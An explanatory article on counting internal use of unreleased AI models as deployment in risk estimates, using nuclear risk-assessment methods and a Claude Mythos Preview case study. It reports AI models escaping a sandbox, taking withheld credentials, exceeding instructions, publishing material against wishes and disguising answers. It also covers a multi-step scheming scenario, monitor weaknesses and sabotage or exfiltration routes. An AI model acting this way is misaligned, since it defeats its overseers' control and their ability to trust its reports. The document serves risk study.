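# Counting internal use of unreleased AI models as deployment in risk estimates

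## What counts as deploying a model, and why a risk estimate needs an answer

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model for work inside the organisation that developed it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use new models for their own research and programming before releasing them to selected partners or the public. This period can last weeks or months, and some models are never released.

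To estimate how often companies deploy a misaligned model, an analyst has to decide when deployment begins. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend and would not approve. The same history yields different frequencies depending on whether the analyst counts a misaligned model that worked for staff for two months before the company scrapped it, or one that misbehaved only in a training run.

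Estimates of this kind borrow their method from nuclear engineering, where analysts had to put figures on accidents that nobody had yet seen.

### Chains of events and their frequencies

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating the risk that a complex system will fail badly. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces it to three questions: what might fail, how probable that failure is, and how much harm would follow. In a nuclear plant, the analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant or an earthquake, and follows it through the plant's safety systems and the operators' responses to an end state, where the analysis stops. Depending on the study, the end state may be the condition of the reactor core, the radioactive material that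 escapes from the plant, or the effects on people living nearby.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains the two kinds of diagram that analysts rely on most. An event tree runs forward from the initiating event and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree runs backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. To estimate how often a path through an event tree occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year on average, and its backup generators fail to start one time in a hundred. The plant then loses both about 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years.

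That multiplication is valid only if the one-in-a-hundred figure already accounts for whatever cut the power. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid and also caused the tsunami that, as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) recounts, flooded the backup generators.

A frequency in this sense is the average number of times an event happens per unit of time, usually a year. Siu and colleagues point out that a frequency of 0.05 a year does not mean that the event happens exactly every twenty years, and that for very rare events the average gap is theoretical because it is too long for anyone to observe. An estimate still needs a time unit, because "five per cent" means little unless the reader knows whether it covers a year or a century. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),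 which studies risks from advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that assessors normally use an interval of one year because it keeps their estimates bounded and consistent.

The first large assessment of this type was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Commercial reactors had run for about fifteen years without a major accident, so the study could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who led it, calculated the probabilities of the chains of component failures that could cause one. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of Thomas Wellock's history of the subject, a plant had some twenty thousand safety components and the work took 60 person-years. The reviewer thinks the study was too simplistic and its headline figures too optimistic.

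The argument about realism continued after Fukushima, when critics complained that PRA gave much lower accident rates than a simple count of the world's accidents. Siu and colleagues reply that such a count treats all plants as interchangeable, even though they differ in design and operation and have had decades of safety improvements. This objection also matters for counts of AI models, since one year's models may differ from the next year's far more than two reactors do.

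### Core damage as a stand-in

The NRC ultimately wants to limit deaths. Under its safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt death that people near a plant already face, with a similar limit for cancer. Calculating deaths directly is laborious because the analyst has to work out how much radioactive material escapes, where it travels, who is in the way and how fast they leave. So regulators commonly stop the analysis at a surrogate end state, an earlier and more frequent event whose rate they use in place of the rare catastrophe's.

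The best-known surrogate is core damage frequency. The NRC's public glossary describes it as an expression of the likelihood that "an accident could cause the fuel in the reactor to be damaged". Siu and colleagues give a stricter technical definition, which covers only accidents that uncover and heat the core until severe fuel damage is expected, and that involve enough of the core to harm public health off site if the material were released.

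The NRC's target was one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. An advisory committee proposed this figure in May 1987, according to the NRC (1997). EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes it as a subsidiary goal that serves as a surrogate for deaths from cancer. *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), a set of slides from the American Nuclear Society, notes that applicants under Part 53, a US licensing rule for reactors, may still seek approval to use surrogates.

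Core damage is a useful surrogate because it precedes the worst releases and engineers can define it fairly exactly. A surrogate can still occur without the catastrophe. For example, a damaged core inside an intact containment building may hurt nobody outside.

Analysts still had to decide which parts of a reactor's life to look at. Early assessments concentrated on reactors running at power. Around 1990, a French study found that the frequency of core damage during low-power operation and shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the frequency at full power. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC then sponsored analyses of these phases at two American plants, and that the need to consider them is now recognized internationally. Analysts kept the same definition of core damage but stopped assuming that the dangerous time was when the plant was doing its main job.

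### The same idea for AI

For AI, the catastrophe at the end of the chain is usually loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Nobody has a record of such events from which to calculate a rate, but an analyst can pick an earlier event in the chain. An obvious candidate is the deployment of a misaligned model, in which case the analyst estimates how many times a year developers deploy one.

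Like core damage in a nuclear reactor, deploying a misaligned model does not always lead to disaster. The model might only cheat on programming tasks, or staff might catch it within a day. Estimating the risk of catastrophe therefore requires two estimates: how often misaligned models are deployed, and how often those deployments cause serious harm.

Researchers have treated deployment as a datable event before. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) defined a "deployment event" for a far more extreme class of system, one that humanity could neither stop nor survive. The event occurs when a system of that class is deployed, or when a system already deployed becomes one. The second route matters for ordinary models too, because developers keep training and altering models that people already use. The definition identifies the moment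 when a system is both deployed and in that class, but it does not specify whose use makes a system "deployed", which is the harder question in 2026.

No published assessment appears to have put a number on the yearly frequency of deploying a misaligned model. Several come near it:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood" and records wide disagreement among experts.
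- *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does offer a figure. It multiplies through a chain of premises, among them the deployment of misaligned systems, and one version of the argument implies a probability of about 5 per cent that the chain ends in existential catastrophe by 2070. Varying the premises moved the result between roughly 1 and 40 per cent. This is a single probability for the whole chain over several decades, so nobody can read a yearly deployment rate off it.
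- The engineer who wrote for MIRI in late 2025 knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left over after its precautions.

Companies publish many test results, but these are not risk estimates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and not a measure of it, so capability scores belong among the inputs to a risk model. Benchmarks for bad behaviour often report how frequently an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) goes out of bounds within a fixed number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that such a rate does not show how dangerous any single attempt is, since a high rate could mean that the agent keeps trying, that the boundary is permissive,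 or both. The rate is even less suitable as an estimate of how many times a year agents would go out of bounds in real use.

Flood models can be checked against flood records. Jackson and colleagues note that AI risk models cannot be tested this way, because the catastrophes have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. This is a decent reason to use a surrogate that happens often enough to observe, and an equally good reason to be modest about precision. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accordingly recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over exact probabilities. Whether counting internal use as deployment could move an estimate from one band to another depends largely on how many misaligned models developers catch before release.

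### From training run to general release

Suppose a company develops a model called Heron during 2026. Training starts on 5 January. At first Heron only learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and it cannot act on anything. On 2 March the company begins training it by trial and reward. Heron now gets tasks, writes and runs code, and operates software tools, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. A developer can run this kind of training in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. But some of Heron's tasks need live websites, so from 2 March its actions can reach the outside world.

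During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. "Heron" therefore refers to a series of slightly different models, and the version that staff try in May may not be exactly the one that customers get in July. On 20 April, testers start evaluating a checkpoint to measure what it can do and how it behaves. They give it internet access in some tests, and they continue evaluating after the next stage begins.

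Staff start using Heron for research and coding on 11 May. Some ask it questions, while others run it as an agent on long jobs, with access to the company's code and computers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes misaligned agents in this role as having a privileged "insider" position, from which they could plausibly influence the training of later models. Staff may also use the model outside its production configuration, the set of instructions, filters and monitors that surrounds it when customers use it.

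A few partner companies get access on 29 June, and general release follows on 27 July. Real developers may skip stages or run them in another order, and many models stop partway through.

### Where each count starts

The names of the three counts below are this reference's own labels, and readers should not expect to find them elsewhere.

| Stage of Heron's life | Starts in 2026 | Release-only count | Internal-use count | Whole-lifecycle count |
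|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text, with no means of acting | 5 January | No | No | No |
| Training with access to real systems | 2 March | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation with access to real systems | 20 April | No | No | Yes |
| Staff use for research and coding | 11 May | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partner access | 29 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General release | 27 July | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the release-only count, a model counts as deployed once people outside the developer can use it. Heron counts as deployed from 29 June, when partners gained access, rather than 27 July, because even a handful of partners are outsiders. Outside testers are a borderline case, but access given only to examine the model counts here as evaluation.

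If internal use counts as deployment, a model is deployed as soon as staff use it, or its agents work for them, inside the company. That moves Heron's deployment date seven weeks earlier, to 11 May.

The whole-lifecycle count also includes training and evaluation runs in which the model can act on real systems, and it starts on 2 March, another ten weeks earlier. That condition excludes Heron's first two months, when the model could only predict text, and any test in a sandbox that contains the model. A run in a sandbox that turns out to leak counts, because the model could act outside it.

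Suppose Heron is misaligned from 2 March onwards. If nobody notices before July, all three counts include one deployment of a misaligned model and differ only in its date. If engineers instead notice on 8 June, after four weeks of staff use, and successfully retrain the model before the partners receive it, the internal-use and whole-lifecycle counts still include one deployment, but the release-only count includes none. If evaluators catch the problem on 27 April, only the whole-lifecycle count includes one.

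The same goes for a model that the company never means to sell. If staff use a misaligned research model every day for a year and no outsider ever uses it, nothing it does in that year enters the release-only count. Counting internal use too can therefore only raise a yearly total or leave it unchanged. A rate per model or per day of use can rise or fall, because the wider count also includes more models and more days on which nothing went wrong.

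## The case for counting internal use, and the case against

In early 2025, many AI companies' safety policies still centred on the day of release. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI models can do, argued that January in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this was too late. It included its own past work among the efforts that had focused on testing models before public release.

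### A product that can harm people who never bought it

Testing before sale suits most products because the person most at risk is the buyer. A carmaker crash-tests a new car, and a toy company looks for parts that a child could choke on. While the car or the toy is still in the factory, it can hurt hardly anybody. METR argued that a powerful AI model is different because it can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. This could happen in three ways:

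- Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use it to do harm.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue aims that nobody gave it. An agent at work inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or win over human supporters. METR added that such things could happen even during training.

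METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It still wanted testing before release, which it thinks can prevent many harms, but it also wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

Only the danger from the model's own aims is a misalignment risk. A thief or a rogue employee can do a lot of damage with a model that behaves as its developer intended, so METR's argument covers more than whether to count internal use as deployment.

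Theft is also a poor reason for singling out internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing one that customers already use, and possibly harder. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a country trying to catch up would still want the internal models, because public ones are months old. Both can be right, since internal models can be more valuable to a thief without being easier to steal. In any case, as METR noted, the risk of theft starts once the weights exist, even if no employee ever uses the model.

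Large developers now accept that AI models can pose risks before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson is quoted as saying in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

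Whether a risk estimate should count internal use depends on whether every path to loss of control has to pass through release, the way the worst reactor accidents pass through core damage. If a misaligned model can do lasting harm while only staff use it, an estimate that counts only released models leaves out that risk.

### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Three months after METR briefly described the danger, Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, set out in detail how it might unfold. Its paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The paper covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, which excludes tools such as a company's in-house spam filter. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best models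 for internal use, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling access to competitors.

Stix and colleagues' first scenario is loss of control, which begins when a company uses a model to automate its own AI research. One danger is that progress becomes so fast that people have less time to check each new model. The paper starts from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing power to train. It then supposes that an internal model raises this to ninefold a year. At that rate, the company makes a threefold improvement, previously a year's progress, every six months. (The paper calls this tripling the rate of progress. Strictly, tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, and a year's progress would take four months.)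 The company then uses the improved model for its research, and the cycle repeats.

The other danger is a model that schemes, which means that it pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Their example runs roughly as follows:

1. The company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, for instance by cutting the cost of training to a third.
2. The impressed developers give it more computing power and more freedom.
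3. The model meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective.
4. It quietly works around some of them and succeeds. Success earns reward, so gathering resources, avoiding oversight and protecting its objective become lasting drives.
5. It hides all this from the developers while its influence over the company's computers and its successor models grows.
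6. By the time somebody notices, copies of the model are at work across the company, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

This scenario involves no customers, but it is hypothetical and depends heavily on the fourth step. A model that skips a tedious check may not have acquired a lasting drive to avoid oversight. When Stix and colleagues wrote, the evidence for scheming consisted of rather incompetent attempts in controlled settings. They also assume that nobody has solved misalignment and that the company has no serious governance of its internal models.

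In the second scenario, the threat comes from a company executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to the next model. They use it to speed up AI research through better software alone, so outsiders see no burst of data centre construction. Gradually or by design, they come to use the model for their own ends. They can now run persuasion campaigns and cyber operations that once required many human accomplices, any of whom might have refused or talked. In the extreme case, they use these powers against an elected government.

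That would be a catastrophe, but it usually wouldn't belong in a count of misaligned models, because the model may be doing exactly what its users ask. A model secretly trained to be loyal to one executive is a borderline case. Whether it is misaligned depends on whether "the developer" means that executive or the company.

### What changes when the users are staff

Both scenarios assume that a company treats a model differently when only its own staff use it. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe several such differences in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

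The first is configuration. Companies usually train a public model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. For research, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to do things that no customer's version can, such as read the company's private code or start training runs. A misbehaviour rate measured in the production configuration may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves inside the company.

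Staff can also have deeper access than customers, who reach a model through an interface that logs their requests and limits what they can do. Some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. In some set-ups, one AI system decides which others to use, with little human oversight.

Internal models may also analyse detailed data about users or help to design the next model. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of public use, because decisions that nobody outside the company can examine shape the models that customers later get. If a misaligned model helps to build its successor, it could pass on a fault that persists after the first model is no longer used.

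These differences may last for weeks or much longer. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the public record shows only that METR had access for three weeks before release. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

Safeguards were also the main concern of Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows at the think tank GovAI. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported for Fortune on their briefing in Washington on 29 September. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with cybersecurity safeguards off may have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not say which. He also suspected that the tests companies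 publish before a release do not represent the conditions in which the models have actually worked.

These claims are fairly cautious. Most of the incidents Gioino recounts happened while companies were testing models, so they are stronger evidence for counting evaluation runs than for counting everyday staff use. But they show that developers sometimes run powerful models without the protections applied to the public versions.

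The last difference is the lack of outside scrutiny. After a release, customers complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. None of this happens with internal use, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the NRC keeps inspectors on site. Counting internal use covers more of the dangerous period, but it relies on records that only the developer holds. OpenAI collects some of these records. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment among the company's methods. But a year without reported problems might mean either that nothing went wrong or that problems went unreported.

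### Fewer users and no hostile customers

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that internal use is far safer than public release. A company has at most thousands of employees, while a popular model has millions of customers. The company also knows who its employees are, and few of them are trying to trick the model into helping with a crime. Kwon and Casper note that this is partly why companies can accept weaker safeguards for internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay that otherwise raises concerns about internal use, concedes that an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after public release.

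But hostile customers mainly create a risk of misuse, whereas a misaligned model can act badly without anyone asking it to. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much a model does, since one engineer can set several agents working for hours on code that will train the next model. Not all employees are harmless, either. Delaney and colleagues treat insiders as one of the two main threats from internal models, along with misbehaviour by the model itself.

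The sceptic is right that scale matters, because wider use gives a rare fault more chances to appear and exposes more people to harm. Scale affects the chance that a deployment ends in serious harm, but not how often deployments happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that two misaligned models a year reach a company's staff and one of them is later released, and that the chance of serious harm is 1 in 400 during each internal period and 1 in 100 after a release. The expected number of serious harms is then 2 × 1/400 + 1 × 1/100, or 0.015 a year. Internal use contributes a third of that, even though its risk per model is a quarter of the risk after release. If the chance during internal use were 1 in 40,000, its share would be about half a per cent, and leaving it out would barely change the estimate.

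This objection is a reason to weight internal and public deployments differently. It is a reason to ignore internal use only if the chance of harm from that use is tiny, and nobody has measured that chance.

### Access that the company can withdraw

If an internal model misbehaves, the developer can switch it off. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company paused limited internal use of a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. METR accepts that stopping internal use prevents further risk from that use, but it considers theft much harder to reverse, because the weights still exist after everyone has stopped using the model.

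But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the instruction, and a scheming model, by definition, tries to prevent anyone from seeing a reason to give it. Switching the model off also leaves its earlier work in place. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned model doing AI research could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data that trains its successors. Engineers would have to find and undo any such changes separately.

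Companies can also withdraw most public models by cutting off customers' access through the company's servers, which METR treats as equivalent to stopping internal use. The main exception is a model whose weights have been published, since anyone may have a copy. If deployments that a company can withdraw did not count, many public releases would also be excluded from the release-only count.

A model that is quickly withdrawn has still been deployed, just as a reactor core has still melted when the containment building holds. Withdrawing it quickly reduces the harm, and also shortens the exposure if the analyst measures exposure in days of use.

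### Where internal deployment begins

A more serious objection is that the wider count blurs the meaning of "deployment". Many people use the word only for release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, describes deployment decisions in terms of releasing AI systems as models, applications or services. A reader who sees "three deployments of misaligned models" might reasonably assume there were three public failures.

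The broader meaning is well established, though. Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could cover more than public release in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts they examined. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for internal and external deployment. Labeling each count clearly resolves most of the confusion over the word.

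An analyst who counts internal use as deployment must still decide what counts as one deployment. Public models are usually released as named versions on known dates, but Kwon and Casper observe that engineers may adjust an internal system continuously and split it into variants. If staff use ten weekly checkpoints of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, and all ten share a fault, the analyst could record either one deployment of a misaligned model or ten.

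The starting date can be just as unclear. Suppose forty engineers get Heron on 11 May and the company plans to give it to most other staff on 1 June. On 25 May the engineers discover that it is misaligned and withdraw it before the wider rollout. An analyst who counts any staff use would record a deployment, but one who counts only widespread use would not. Both thresholds are workable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, asked AI companies in a survey whether outside safety tests finished before or after "broad internal deployment". Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, reproduces a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models from when most employees could use them.

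Charnock and colleagues reject definitions of internal deployment that cover only models available "exclusively" to the developer, because a model that customers also use may do equally sensitive work inside the company. They would define an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that outsiders cannot use.

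The choice of definition makes little difference to a tally of models, since each model enters the internal-use count only once, but it matters a good deal when counting days of internal use. Heron's internal deployment ends after 49 days under the "exclusively" definition, when partners get access on 29 June, but continues under the task-based definition for as long as Heron helps to build later models.

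Delaney and colleagues also include internal versions of released models that have fewer filters or wider permissions. Such a version might misbehave even if the public one does not, and an analyst who stopped looking at internal use on release day would miss it.

This objection bears directly on counting, unlike the ones about users and withdrawal. An analyst can choose and state a unit and a threshold, but another careful analyst might choose differently and get a different number from the same events.

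### Release rules and the gap behind them

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the remaining objection, that acting on these worries by making release harder could backfire. Its author reasons that a model which automates AI research helps determine the goals of its successor. By the time regulators consider whether the successor is safe to release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Delaying only the release would come too late to prevent this. It would also leave the public and outside researchers with older models while the company's internal models keep improving, so society would have less chance to understand what is coming. The author tentatively advises delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

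There are still good reasons to delay release. The essay accepts that holding back a model with dangerous capabilities probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also grants that rivals can use a publicly released model to speed up their own AI research, which its author thinks may be the biggest drawback of early release. AI Frontiers adds that security firms can use the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", using the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

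The essay's argument is about policy, and whether governments should encourage early or late release does not affect how many misaligned models companies deployed last year. But anyone who finds the essay persuasive has a reason to prefer the internal-use count, because a release-only count can make delay look safer than it is. If a company postpones the release of a misaligned model by six months, its release-only count for those months is lower even though staff are using the model every day.

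Policies aimed at internal use would avoid some of this. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) calls for safeguards that also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Brinton goes further and proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. Under that rule, a company could not use a model to develop its successor until the model was public. Brinton puts the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about 5 points on METR's chart from late February to late September 2026, though it is hard to say how much extra danger that represents.

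Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did, a count of released models would exclude all of them.

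## Claude Mythos Preview: weeks of use inside Anthropic before the announcement

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic published a system card (a long account of a model's abilities, tests and faults) that day, along with a separate assessment of the harm the model might do inside the company.

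### From first access to announcement

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff could normally start using a new model once it had passed the checks made in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour review before letting staff use it, which it had never done before.

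During those 24 hours, only a small test group could use the model, and nobody could run it as an agent in the company's internal tools. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, and they pressed the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no sign of a consistent misaligned goal, although the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Research leaders then lifted the block, and staff got access on 24 February.

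The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important and overlooked detail. The review was also coarse. Anthropic later concluded that the testers had not tried the model enough on long tasks, and that they had concentrated on blatant failures because they had little time. The most worrying behaviour "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". Anthropic admits that when it first gave the model to staff, it did not know how much risk these early versions posed.

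Staff used Mythos Preview widely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists uses in research, model training, security and work on safeguards. The model often ran as an autonomous agent and could do many jobs that would take a human specialist hours or days. It had no permission to manage access controls, but could have attempted most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* states that Claude Mythos Preview was available internally for "at least six weeks". The period from 24 February to 7 April is exactly 42 days, or six weeks.

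When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it offered the model only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model generally because Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had earlier shared some early versions with a few outsiders, whom it calls external pilot users, but it does not say when.

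### What went wrong during internal use

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all of them with versions older than the final one. Its examples include the following:

- In a test, a simulated user told a version that staff were already using to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, and then, on its own initiative, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The researcher learned of the escape from the model's email, while eating a sandwich in a park.
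- While preparing some code-related material for an employee, the model posted it publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, against the employee's wishes.
- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. It stopped every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running, despite warnings to be careful.
- In several cases, the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately kept from it, including some for messaging and for Anthropic's own services.
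- One version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method. It went on to submit an answer of its own, and reasoned that this should not look too accurate.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks in these cases and had no hidden aim. The early versions were still misaligned if the term covers any model that takes actions its developer would not approve. An analyst who reserves the term for models with lasting hidden goals would record no misaligned deployment here under any of the three counts.

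Most of Anthropic's published rates come from an automated system in which Claude Opus 4.6 reads records of internal use afterward. The system usually counts completions, which are single responses from the model, and one agent session can contain many. The figures for training come from a separate review of several hundred thousand transcripts.

| Behaviour | How often | Denominator | From internal use? |
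|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round restrictions to finish a task | Less than 0.01% | Completions | Yes |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% | Completions | Yes |
| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% | Completions | Yes |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Less than 0.0002% | Completions | Yes |
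| Trying to manipulate an AI judge of its work | Fewer than 10 cases | None given | Yes |
| Clear cover-ups | Less than one in a million | Transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Yes |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | About 0.05% (about 0.01% succeeded) | Training episodes | No, training |
| Gaining extra access after meeting a block | About 0.2% | Training episodes | No, training |

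In the final version, the monitors found no clear dishonesty, cover-ups or attempts to manipulate a judge, but they still found some attempts to get around restrictions and some confidential material on outside pages.

The percentages for internal use are upper limits, and nobody outside Anthropic can convert them into counts without the total number of completions. In 10 million completions, "less than 0.01%" would allow for fewer than 1,000 attempts to get round restrictions. Measuring per completion also makes the behaviour look rarer than it might seem to a user. If a typical session had 100 completions and no session had more than one attempt, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean an attempt in one session in a hundred. The higher rates in training do not show that the model behaved worse there, because they were measured per episode, which is a whole attempt at a task, and a different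 system reviewed the episodes.

The ceilings also cover only what the monitors caught. The monitors checked most but not all of the staff's agent traffic, and in the early weeks Anthropic used a version that did not reason before giving a verdict. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring. Of ten types of moderately difficult attack, the early version largely stopped five, and its replacement scored 7.5 out of ten. On seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, however, the replacement caught five and the early version caught six.

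Even when the monitors flag an event, a person may never see it. A second stage discards about 95 per cent of the flags from one of the two monitors, and staff read roughly 50 runs a week. Two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs were missed at the second stage.

After the early incidents in internal use, Anthropic also added training tasks that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or working around obstacles destructively. The company has not seen the same severe misbehaviour in the final version, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Staff were therefore using the earlier versions while the company found and reduced the problem.

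### How Anthropic's risk reports treat internal use

Anthropic had been assessing this kind of risk since 2025. Its verdict hardly moved until August 2026, but its reasons changed a good deal.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made a practice assessment, mainly of the model Claude Opus 4. They looked at sabotage, by which they meant misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) made three claims about Opus 4:

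- It was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

The evidence came from capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring and experience with similar models. In one test, Opus 4 had to do a harmless task and a harmful one together without getting caught, but it could not avoid mentioning the harmful one when it reasoned in writing. The report then examined nine routes to catastrophe, concentrating on use inside Anthropic or a major government, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic gave no number because it did not think anyone understood the routes well enough to agree on a precise probability.

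In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. It based its argument on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, an alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, made the same case. Internal use had already produced some warning signs, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". The overall risk was again "very low but not negligible".

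With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could no longer rely much on the model being incapable of causing harm. Its April update acknowledged that the model might be able to do every task the harmful routes required, if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore assessed separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. This analysis has the structure of an event tree, but Anthropic described the branches in words instead of giving them probabilities.

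The update considers six routes:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time
2. sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research
3. planting weaknesses in code for later models to use
4. corrupting the training data of later models
5. copying model weights to outside computers and running there
6. running an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's own computers for a sustained period.

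All six routes begin with use inside the company. Anthropic left out routes that depend on outside use because few outsiders had the model. An estimate limited to released models would have excluded everything this one covers.

Anthropic rated the factors that reduce the risk from each route, and rated none higher than "moderate". It was least reassured about the unmonitored copy. It thought it somewhat plausible that the model would start one to get around a limit on a task, but had no evidence that the model would then use the copy for harm.

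Anthropic had also tested its auditors by training a model to sabotage code under particular conditions. The auditors failed to detect the problem, although the monitoring system caught the behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably carried the most alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the expert leads them up harder climbs.

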